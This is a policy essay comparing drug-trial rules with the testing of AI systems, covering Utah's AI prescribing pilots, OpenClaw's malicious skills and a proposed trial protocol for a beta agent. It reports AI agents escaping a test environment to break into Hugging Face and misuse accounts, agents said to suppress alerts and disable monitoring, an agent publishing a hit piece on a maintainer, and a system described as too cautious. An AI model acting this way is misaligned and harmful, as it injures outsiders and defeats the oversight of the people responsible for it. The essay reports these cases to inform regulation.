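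No test registered under Article 60 has become publicly known, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entries unless the company agrees to publish them. The Commission's *Article 71* says that most of the database holding these entries will be public, with exceptions that include tests. Drug trials in the EU, by contrast, go into a public register, so patients and rival researchers can find out that a trial exists.

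The database may not be ready. Press reports republished in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* suggest that registration of high-risk systems has been delayed to the second half of 2027, although the legal duty to register may already apply. If the section for tests is late too, even a company that wants to follow the rules could be unable to test lawfully, because registration is one of the conditions for a lawful test. A test that misses any condition can count as placing the product on the market.

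## Prescribing AI in Utah: physician review that loosens in stages

Utah, unlike the EU, publishes the terms on which companies may test AI on real people. Two of its contracts cover systems that prescribe medicine. The system from Doctronic, a New York startup, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Nolla Health's system, which started in October 2026, assesses acne and writes the first prescription. Both can send orders to a pharmacy, so their mistakes can affect a patient's health. Physicians check every order at first and a smaller share later.

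Utah normally lets only licensed practitioners prescribe. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relax a state rule for one company for up to twelve months, with possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The company's safety plan becomes part of the contract, much as a protocol is part of an IND.

### How the two systems prescribe

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out how Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and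 recent illness. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it orders another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it must pass the patient to a physician.

The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. About 190 drugs were eligible at launch, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). They range from vitamin D to blood thinners, where a wrong decision can lead to a stroke or serious bleeding.

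Nolla's system has a harder task but a much shorter list of drugs. It assesses photographs of the patient's face and their answers to medical questions, then chooses from approved topical treatments such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsafe. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. These limits don't exclude all women who could become pregnant, whereas the FDA's 1977 policy on early drug trials did.

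The table shows how physician review loosens. The Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The last column applies the rule of three, assuming physicians find no serious errors in a stage.

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Highest rate compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
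| Doctronic 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.3% |
| Doctronic 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Depends on the sample |
| Nolla 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Nolla 2 | 500 | Daily, afterwards | 0.6% |
| Nolla 3 | Everyone later | A sample, weekly | Depends on the sample |

The state's own description of pilots like Nolla's differs in places. It lists required approval of each prescription by two physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. Under weekly review, a fault that appears on a Monday could affect a week's patients, rather than a day's under the other schedule.

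### What patients learn, and who is liable

Before Doctronic's system discusses a renewal, it must tell the patient the company's name, that they are talking to an AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures. The company also promised to notify patients of the program, obtain their consent and let them ask for a physician at any point.

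The required disclosures give patients more information than a beta's terms of use usually do, but less than a drug trial participant would receive. They do not include the risks, the alternatives, how often physicians have disagreed with the system, or the current stage of review. A patient might accept an AI's decision if a physician must approve it, but refuse if there is a 90% chance that no physician will look at it.

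Utah law separately requires people in regulated occupations, including medicine, to disclose their use of AI. Nolla had to submit its user terms to the state before launch, and patients can ask for a free video or phone consultation with a physician at any hour. Unlike most drug sponsors, Nolla can charge from the start. Bruce (2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

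Utah's liability rules are much stricter than those AI companies set for themselves. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids user terms that limit the company's liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" from the system's outputs. Anthropic's terms for its browser agent cap what users can claim. Utah also requires companies in these pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure, which makes it more likely that a company can pay an injured patient who wins a lawsuit.

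The physicians' position is less clear. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the state's FAQ presents this as proof that a practitioner is accountable for it, with the usual licensing standards "untouched". But in Doctronic's contract, the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who is merely the named prescriber, relies on the AI and has no contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the physician's license is largely safe from the division if the system makes a bad decision in the third stage. The name on the prescription therefore protects the patient less than it seems to.

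### What brings the physicians back

Under the rules for pilots like Nolla's, the company must notify the state within 24 hours of a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe injury. Once the company reports the event, the system's independent prescribing pauses immediately, and physicians go back to approving every order. A single disagreement with a reviewing physician, or a milder adverse event, leads to a full review of that case.

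This is closer to a trial's stopping rule than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had in the releases described earlier. The trigger is in writing, an outside authority hears about it, and the consequence does not depend on the company's judgment. Returning to full review is also less disruptive than withdrawing the product, since patients can still get their prescriptions. A company may therefore be less tempted to argue that an injury was not severe. It must still hear about the injury first, though, and someone who reacts badly to a cream may stop using it without reporting the reaction.

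Doctronic's contract has weaker triggers. The company must report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of, but the contract sets no deadline for reporting individual cases and does not say which findings would require a return to full physician review. If the company breaks its obligations and cannot produce a plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses.

The state can also end either pilot at any time, for any reason. It does not need to prove that the product is dangerous, as the FDA would have had to do to force Elevidys off the market. Once a pilot ends, the ordinary prescribing rules apply again and the company has no right to continue.

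### Are 100 patients enough?

If physicians find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Patients in this stage are well protected because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches them, so the small number of cases is a concern only when deciding whether to move to the second stage. In the second stage the system prescribes before anyone checks, and 500 cases without a serious error would lower the upper limit to about 0.6%.

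Staged physician review is probably sufficient for the risks of the drugs themselves. The usual problem with acne creams is irritated skin, which normally recovers when the patient stops using them. A trial of several thousand people would be out of proportion to the risk that software sometimes picks the second-best cream.

A missed diagnosis is more serious. If the system mistook another disease for acne in 0.6% of cases, 60 of every 10,000 patients would get the wrong treatment, and some might put off seeing a dermatologist because they thought they had already been diagnosed correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often doctors make the same mistake, and neither stage has a comparison group to measure this.

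The exclusions are also harder to test than the total number of patients would suggest. To advance, a system must have "zero missed hard stops", meaning that it never treats a patient it should have blocked. Suppose 2% of applicants are pregnant. About 10 of every 500 applicants would then be pregnant, and catching all 10 is compatible with a miss rate as high as 26% for such patients. Nolla could test this far better with several thousand invented patients. Utah has outside auditors try to break the safeguards, which is the right approach for rare cases like these.

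Doctronic's pilot had a similar weakness. Originally, the whole system could advance after 250 patients, even if only a handful took blood thinners. The state has since changed the contract so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. This was an improvement, because good results with allergy pills are weak evidence of how well the system handles blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

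In the final stage, physicians review only a sample of renewals. If 10 of 1,000 renewals in a month are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample has about a 40% chance. Sampling will usually find a persistent fault within a few months, but most of the affected patients will already have taken the medicine. A company could do better by having physicians review every renewal for the riskiest drugs and a sample of the rest.

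Doctronic also plans to train the AI further on clinical outcomes, but the contract does not require the patient count to restart after such an update.

### How high to set the bar

Doctronic's contract lists what the company will measure, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing score. A third Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI chatbot renews psychiatric medicines, requires a physician agreement rate of more than 98% on the first 250 decisions and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

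The first of these tests separates better systems from worse ones fairly well. A system has an 89% chance of passing if physicians would agree with it 99% of the time in the long run, but a 13% chance if they would agree 97% of the time. The state requires at least 95% agreement for pilots like Nolla's. Nolla told the press that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so the company would expect to pass.

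Agreement between the physician and the AI is an imperfect measure. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may be inclined to accept it, and both may make the same mistake if a patient forgets to mention a drug. The seriousness of the disagreements also matters, since one missed drug interaction is more worrying than five trivial disputes over which cream to use. Doctronic rates the risk of each disagreement, which is more useful than the percentage alone.

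### What the Doctronic pilot has found so far

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, co-written by the company's chief executive. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Treating urgent-care patients is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure pill, so the study supported running a pilot but not skipping the first stage.

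After about three months, the state published an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had classed its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team had found ways a user might deliberately manipulate the system, but the state judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed and that other safeguards would stop the system from supplying controlled substances.

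Physicians were still authorizing every request, so the lack of incidents is evidence that the AI and physicians were safe together, but it doesn't show how the AI would perform alone. The disagreements are more informative because, in each one, the AI's decision might have gone through without physician review.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair standard, since good physicians sometimes decide differently, but the slides give no figures. They also describe the system as generally too cautious. Excess caution does little harm while a physician is available to take over, but a patient who is wrongly refused and does not follow up could run out of medicine.

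Results for the first five months came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system generally agreed with physicians, but that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new state decision.

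### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot to stop immediately. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also rejected the idea that renewals are clerical work. A physician who renews a prescription should check for side effects and new interactions and ask whether the drug still helps, and a patient who misses these checks may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

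The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks about the things the board listed, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

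The reply was a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, because patients faced little extra risk in the first stage. It was less convincing about the later stages, when most renewals would go out without a physician's approval. The board's complaint about timing was also fair, since the state could have consulted it before the launch, much as a drug sponsor must consult an ethics board. The state has since changed its process so that a working group of the medical board discusses proposals with it, and outside evaluators will vet new ones.

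Other critics worried about supervision. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever someone makes clinical decisions "without appropriate physician oversight". Doctors' groups have an interest in keeping work that only doctors may do, but they could still be right about the risk. The state and Doctronic reply that many Utahns lack a physician nearby. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have areas short of primary care doctors. Someone who would otherwise go without blood pressure pills may be better off with a slightly worse decision today than waiting six weeks for a better one.

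The argument for access is strongest if the pilot reaches such people. As of its spring update, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes a commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello, who credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. TechRepublic reports that in the same commentary she also found limited evidence from before the launch and unanswered questions about accountability.

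Critics also wanted the AI to have more information about the patient. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require Doctronic to consult patients' health records. It assessed the benefits relative to the information doctors have when they renew prescriptions, which is a sensible comparison because many doctors don't have the full record either. The slides for the medical board list improved health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

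### The FDA's part

Utah can relax its own rules but not federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) also examines the FDA's role in the Doctronic pilot. The state replies that its agreements do not interfere with the FDA's authority. This is true, but it doesn't show that the companies have met the FDA's requirements.

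National authorities have also been working on staged schemes. In September 2026 the UK's National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare proposed a provisional authorization nicknamed the "L-plate", after the sign that learner drivers must display on their cars. The FDA's pilot for medical devices that use generative AI dates from the same month. A national scheme could spare companies from negotiating with each state and answer Gerke's question more clearly than Utah can.

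However, FDA clearance would not by itself show that a device helps patients. A 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* found that researchers had tested only 3 of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices for their effect on patient outcomes. The FDA clears many devices because they are similar enough to one already on sale, and measures such as accuracy on stored images can be enough for a low-risk tool. But hospitals and patients may take clearance as proof that a device improves outcomes, even when nobody has tested whether it does.

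Utah's pilots could end the same way. They mainly measure agreement with physicians, which stands in for patients' health much as micro-dystrophin did in the accelerated approval of Elevidys. Doctronic's later benchmarks add patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, but neither would show whether patients' blood pressure is under control. The state plans to look at health and economic effects later, and its slides list a "clinical trial framework" among four possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. Utah could start by offering Doctronic to randomly chosen patients at a few clinics, then comparing how many patients with and without the offer ran out of medicine or went to the hospital.

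## Where the comparison with medicine fails

Utah could copy much of a drug trial because its pilots resemble one. In each, a named company offers a system that does one job, and a physician can judge whether each decision was right. A general-purpose agent does many jobs, changes every few weeks and may run inside another company's product, so some of the conditions that medical rules rely on are missing.

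Under approval regulation, a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that this system suits drugs because regulators can identify the product and the firm behind it, measure the main risks, and see that testing and development are taking place. They were writing about the most advanced AI models and were mainly concerned with catastrophes. Rules for investigational products demand less of a regulator, who judges a plan for limited use rather than whether the product is good enough for everyone. An agent may therefore be a reasonable candidate for trial-style rules even if it is a poor one for approval regulation.

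### Deciding what counts as the product

Every tablet in a drug trial contains the same compound, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and safeguards, any of which the company can change overnight. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training, or new software around a model, can alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs new tests.

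Suppose a company gives an agent to 10,000 users, sees no serious losses, and then updates it. By the rule of three, the company has ruled out loss rates above 3 in 10,000 for the old version. If that evidence counts for the new version, the company may be relying on tests of software that no longer exists. If it doesn't count, and the company updates the agent after every 10,000 users, it can never rule out a lower rate for any version.

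Medicine has partly solved this problem for devices. When a sponsor finds a minor design fault during a study, US rules generally let it fix the fault and notify the FDA within five working days, while significant changes need approval first. For devices that use AI, the FDA also accepts makers' plans that describe future updates and the tests each must pass. These plans work best when the device has a narrow purpose. A maker can run the same test after every update to software that looks for strokes in brain scans, but no single test covers everything people do in a browser. A company could avoid this problem by limiting an agent to a few tasks during its trial.

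Identifying the responsible firm is usually easier. A travel company that builds a booking agent on OpenAI's model knows its own customers and tools, while OpenAI knows the model. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such companies often lack the expertise and inside information to test as thoroughly as the model's developer. But drug law already allows a drug's sponsor to be a different firm from the one that discovered it. A law could likewise make the company that offers the agent to users its sponsor, if it also required the model's developer to warn that company before changing the model.

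### OpenClaw, an agent without a sponsor

That solution assumes a company offers the agent. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers, connect to a language model of their choice and control through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and it became very popular in early 2026. Its license lets anyone copy, change and pass on the code.

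*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 2,151 changes to the main code in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026, more than 500 a day. Users also add "skills", written instructions that teach the agent a task. The number of skills in OpenClaw's public registry rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days. Two people with different skills installed are using different products, so one person's experience is poor evidence of how the agent will work for the other.

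Some of the strangers who write these skills are criminals. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills posing as useful tools in the six days to February 1, 2026. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, so other users' feedback provided little protection. The registry's three automated scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked. In a sample that two reviewers examined by hand, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that needed a closer look. The sample was small and came from older skills, so the rates may differ for the whole registry.

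A drug sponsor can enforce its restrictions by refusing to supply a clinic, but nobody could restrict who used OpenClaw because its developers had already given the code to everyone. One of its maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for people who could not work from a command line, but could not stop them from using it. The developers also designed it as a personal agent on a private device, but by late March about 500,000 copies were reachable from the public internet, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents.

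The developers could not recall the agent either. On January 29 they released a version that fixed several serious security flaws. Security researchers then found control panels that outsiders could reach at 28,663 internet addresses in 76 countries, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Of the exposed copies, 78% were still running older versions, according to HEAL Security. People who leave an agent exposed are probably also slow to update it, so the figure for all users may have been lower. Still, the developers had no list of users to contact, whereas Merrell had a list of the doctors who received its thalidomide, though it was slow to share it.

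Some of the harm fell on people who had never installed the agent. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to his messages. Boyd says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. Those contacts had not chosen, as he had, to take a risk with unfinished software.

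Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. The agent searched his past work and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active and nobody had claimed responsibility. According to Shambaugh's own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator later contacted him and described the project as a "social experiment". The operator had switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and had left it running for six days after the article appeared.

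A doctor who wanted to run an unapproved experiment would need patients, premises and a supply of the drug, and would risk losing a license. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh needed a computer and a few accounts. The companies that supply the models can cut off an account they know is causing harm, but an operator can move to another supplier or run a downloadable model at home. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh called in a Shamblog post for rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable. Trial-style rules for agents like this one would depend on such measures, because a regulator cannot order an unknown person to stop.

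### Which risks can be measured

Drug regulators know where to look for most dangers. For example, the liver processes many drugs, and researchers have established tests for liver damage and data on how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance that make AI's dangers harder to assess. People may know the possible harms but not how likely each one is, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Or they may fail to imagine a harm. Testers who attack a model mostly try things somebody has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this limitation to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

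They consider the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. This argument is much weaker for the everyday failures of a beta agent. If a company hears about wrong purchases, deleted files and unapproved messages, it can count them about as well as researchers can count headaches in a drug trial.

Medicine has also faced harms that nobody foresaw, such as thalidomide's limb defects. Limiting how many people are exposed and following them up can reduce such harm even when nobody knows what to look for. These methods fail if the danger appears only at a large scale. A pilot with 1,000 users would not show what happens when millions of shopping agents react to one another's purchases.

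### The Hugging Face intrusion

Limiting the number of users does not protect people who are harmed before a model has any users. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never meant to release (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find information that would help them with the test. They also used accounts on four other online services.

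Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, such as passwords and keys, used by its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or data. It did not know whose agents were responsible when it published the disclosure on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own.

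The rules for drug trials would not have helped, because they protect participants and this test had none. An ethics board that asked whom the test might injure would probably have heard that it involved only software. A laboratory that studies dangerous germs is a better comparison, because it needs secure containment long before anyone considers giving a product to patients.

For the public, an AI model's laboratory stage may even be the most dangerous one, since developers sometimes remove the safeguards that a released model would have. California makes this point in a lawsuit against OpenAI, and also alleges that the company told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found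 the same problem and that it has since strengthened its own safeguards (Associated Press, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Developers have a good reason to test models without safeguards, because they may otherwise underestimate what a criminal could do with them, but the containment then cannot depend on the model's own behavior.

Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that an unreleased model is riskier than a failed drug on a shelf. They were mainly concerned that other people would steal or copy it, but at OpenAI the risk arose without any theft.

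The incident also shows how little outsiders can see of AI testing. Hospitals, ethics boards and the FDA all know when a drug trial is under way. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008 which found that, five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could detect the training of a very large model from the computing power it uses. That would not reveal how a company tests the model afterwards, or that somebody has built a new agent around an existing model.

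They do not think these obstacles are permanent. When US drug regulation began in 1906, regulators had no power to block a drug before it went on sale, and the FDA gained that power only in the 1930s.

### Why consent cannot cover everyone

Hugging Face, Shambaugh and Boyd's contacts never agreed to take part in an experiment, and it is hard to see how anyone could have asked them. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, explains why this problem is general. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to assess its benefits and risks. Releasing such a technology is therefore an experiment on society, whether or not its maker calls it one.

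Two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Martin and Schinzinger, proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Van de Poel objects that nobody can identify everyone whom a new technology might affect. Even if somebody could, requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block a technology that might greatly benefit the rest. In a drug trial, a patient who refuses usually decides only for herself, since most of the risk is hers alone. People who live near a chemical plant share a single risk, so one neighbor's refusal would decide for all of them. Finally, consent has to be informed, and the necessary information about a new technology may not exist.

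Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of the people it represents. Van de Poel replies that they did not say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must be, any one member still has a veto. If a majority is enough, the people who voted no have not consented.

His argument is strong for outsiders but weaker for an agent's users, because the company knows who its users are and one person can turn down a beta without stopping anyone else from trying it. Users can also consent to unknown risks, just as a volunteer in an early drug trial can knowingly accept that some dangers are still undiscovered. Companies should therefore still ask their users for informed consent, but they need another way to justify the risk to everyone else.

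Van de Poel went back to the principles behind consent. He grouped the obligations in three codes of research ethics under four principles of bioethics, then adapted them to technology to produce a list of sixteen conditions.

| Principle | Conditions for an experimental technology |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor while respecting privacy; be able and willing to stop; contain risks; expand deliberately; keep the experiment flexible and avoid dependence on the technology; do not weaken society's ability to recover |
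| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from a democratically legitimate body; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude, protect or particularly benefit vulnerable people; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

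Collective approval replaces individual consent. A majority might vote to sacrifice a few people for its own benefit, so the remaining conditions give individuals some protection. Several of these conditions are easy to apply to agents. A company could make its agent identify itself in every message and stop when a recipient asks, which would give outsiders a limited right to withdraw. It could also set aside money for people the agent injures.

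Other conditions are too vague to settle much. One requires an agent to offer some social benefit, but almost any useful product does, so the condition would exclude very few agents. Van de Poel chose it over the medical requirement that benefits outweigh risks because nobody can weigh unknown risks, but this sets a lower standard when the risks are least understood. It is also unclear which body should approve an agent. A parliament cannot review every update, so it would have to delegate approval to a regulator or a board. A regulator would need firmer rules than this list, which Van de Poel intends as a framework for debate and says stronger moral reasons can override on any item.

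### How medicine treats people who did not volunteer

Medicine sometimes exposes outsiders to risk too. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which a vaccinated child can pass to other people. This usually makes them immune, but in rare cases the virus regains its ability to paralyze. Health authorities accepted the risk because polio itself was far more dangerous.

In 2017, researchers at the University of Antwerp gave two new versions of the oral polio vaccine to 30 volunteers, who spent four weeks in a containment facility so that they would not infect anyone outside. An AI company can similarly test a new agent on made-up inboxes and shops, then let it contact only people who have agreed to hear from it.

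An agent may be harder to contain than a weakened virus because it could look for ways to escape. Carpenter and Ezell also note that infectious disease specialists know at least some of the warning signs to look for. The polio vaccine is a useful precedent for first testing a product where it cannot reach outsiders, but it does not justify later exposing them to a product that offers them no benefit comparable to protection from polio.

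A patient whose heart has stopped cannot consent to a study, and nobody knows in advance whose heart will stop. Section 50.24 of the FDA's consent rules therefore lets an ethics board approve some emergency studies without prior consent. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and they must stand to benefit directly. The study must also be impracticable to carry out without the exception. A physician not involved in the study must agree with the board's findings.

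Before the study starts, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and tell the public about the plan, its risks and its expected benefits. An independent data monitoring committee oversees the study. The researchers try to reach a relative while there is still time to treat the patient, and must inform the patient or family as soon as they can. After the study, they publish the results for the community and other researchers.

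Community consultation has limits. In a US trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme in the mid-2000s, residents could opt out by wearing a special bracelet, but only if they had heard about the study. Critics also objected that some patients continued to receive the substitute in the hospital, where donated blood was available. Consulting the community does not make up for withholding a good alternative.

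An ordinary beta agent could not qualify for an exception like this. The people who receive its emails are not dying, and most of them gain nothing from the test. But researchers who follow this procedure give outsiders a say without asking each one for consent. A company could similarly consult a community, such as the maintainers of open-source software, before letting an agent submit code to them. It could publish its plan, start with projects that volunteer, and report the results. Shambaugh's project could then have declined to take part. No such community exists for an agent that can email anyone in the world, which is a reason to restrict whom it can contact at first.

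### Where agents are easier to test than drugs

An agent can leave a detailed record of what it did. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion and used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours, which it says would usually take days. FDA inspectors spent weeks interviewing doctors about thalidomide and still could not find every patient.

Logs have gaps, though. The Associated Press writes that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company therefore needs to store an agent's records where the agent cannot change them. A log may also show that an agent sent an email but not that the recipient lost a job because of it. A complete log of someone's inbox contains other people's private messages, so a company has to limit who can read it and for how long.

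Software also makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. When a patient develops a rash, a doctor can stop the drug and see whether the rash disappears, but giving the drug again to confirm the cause would often be dangerous. An AI company can copy the task that went wrong and run it hundreds of times on both the old and the new version without affecting anyone. It needs many runs because a model may respond differently to the same request. If the new version is at fault, the company can restore the old one for everybody, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Such a rollback requires central control, which OpenClaw's developers lacked, and it doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

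AI companies' biggest advantage over drug companies may be that they can run randomized trials cheaply. A drug company has to recruit patients, pay hospitals and manufacture a placebo. An AI company can assign half its users to a new version with a few lines of code. Suppose the old version sends an unapproved message for 1 in 1,000 users each week, and the update doubles the rate. A one-week trial would need about 23,500 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few drug trials are that large, but a popular agent could easily have enough users. The company could also repeat the trial for every major update, which would solve much of the problem of testing a product that keeps changing.

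A company that can expose 23,500 people to an untested version should still run a smaller pilot before the comparison. The comparison also has to measure the right thing, which OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update failed to do.

Harm to outsiders is harder to measure by comparing users of the beta with users of the old version. If beta agents flood a software project with bad code, its maintainers have less time for everyone, including contributors who use the old version. Both groups then suffer, so the trial underestimates the damage. Vaccine researchers have the same problem, since vaccinating some people in a village can also protect their neighbors. They sometimes randomize whole villages instead of individuals, and an AI company could do the same with whole projects or workplaces. It would usually need more users to get as precise an answer as it would by randomizing individuals,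 because people in the same workplace tend to have similar experiences.

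## A trial protocol for a beta AI agent: a worked example

A company that runs an agent on its own servers can limit who uses the agent, cap what it spends and record what it does. OpenClaw's developers could not limit who used theirs. Such a company could borrow much of a drug trial's structure, although it would need to change some of the rules and drop a few that make no sense for software.

### Which medical rules carry over

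| Mechanism | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written protocol | Nearly unchanged | Any company can state in advance whom it will admit, what it will count and when it will stop |
| Users' informed consent, without waivers | Nearly unchanged | The company knows its users and can ask each of them |
| Small first group, then a wait | Nearly unchanged | Common faults show up among a few users |
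| Independent monitoring committee | Nearly unchanged | Experts need only the records and the authority to act on them |
| Stopping rule | Nearly unchanged | A company can count wrong payments much as researchers count side effects |
| Ban on promoting the product as safe | Nearly unchanged | Such claims undermine consent for any unproven product |
| Dose limits | After redesign | The limits have to cover money and types of action |
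| Exclusion criteria | After redesign | The danger depends largely on what is in a person's accounts |
| Ethics review | After redesign | The board must also consider people who receive the agent's messages |
| Incident reporting | After redesign | Non-users need a way to complain, and logs can reveal what nobody reports |
| Approval of changes | After redesign | Agents change too often for anyone to approve every update beforehand |
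| Limits on charging | After redesign | Many participants already pay the company for other services |
| Starting dose based on animal tests | No | No formula converts test scores into a safe number of users |
| Placebo | No | Users would notice at once that an agent did nothing |
| Trials lasting several years | No | The company would replace the model before the trial ended |

*Investigational Device Exemptions* (2020), the US device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, also bans promotion, so the ban is not specific to drugs. A more serious problem is that AI companies have no formula for a starting dose, not even a rough one. TGN1412's developer at least had a method, dividing a monkey dose by 500, and the result was still badly wrong. An AI company should therefore start with few real users, however good its laboratory results look.

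### An illustrative protocol

This example protocol is for an imaginary agent that reads a person's email, writes and sends replies, and pays small bills. The agent's maker is also imaginary, and the limits are round numbers that a real company would need to justify.

| Stage | Participants | What the agent may do | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented inboxes | None | Anything, inside a sealed imitation of email and payment services | Does it keep to its limits when hired attackers try to mislead it? |
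| 2. Silent running | 50 | Read real email and record what it would have done | How often would it have done something the user did not want? |
| 3. Approved actions | 200, starting with 10 for a week | Act once the user has approved each step | Do users notice bad proposals? |
| 4. Limited independence | 1,000 for one month | Act alone within fixed limits | Is the rate of serious events acceptable? |
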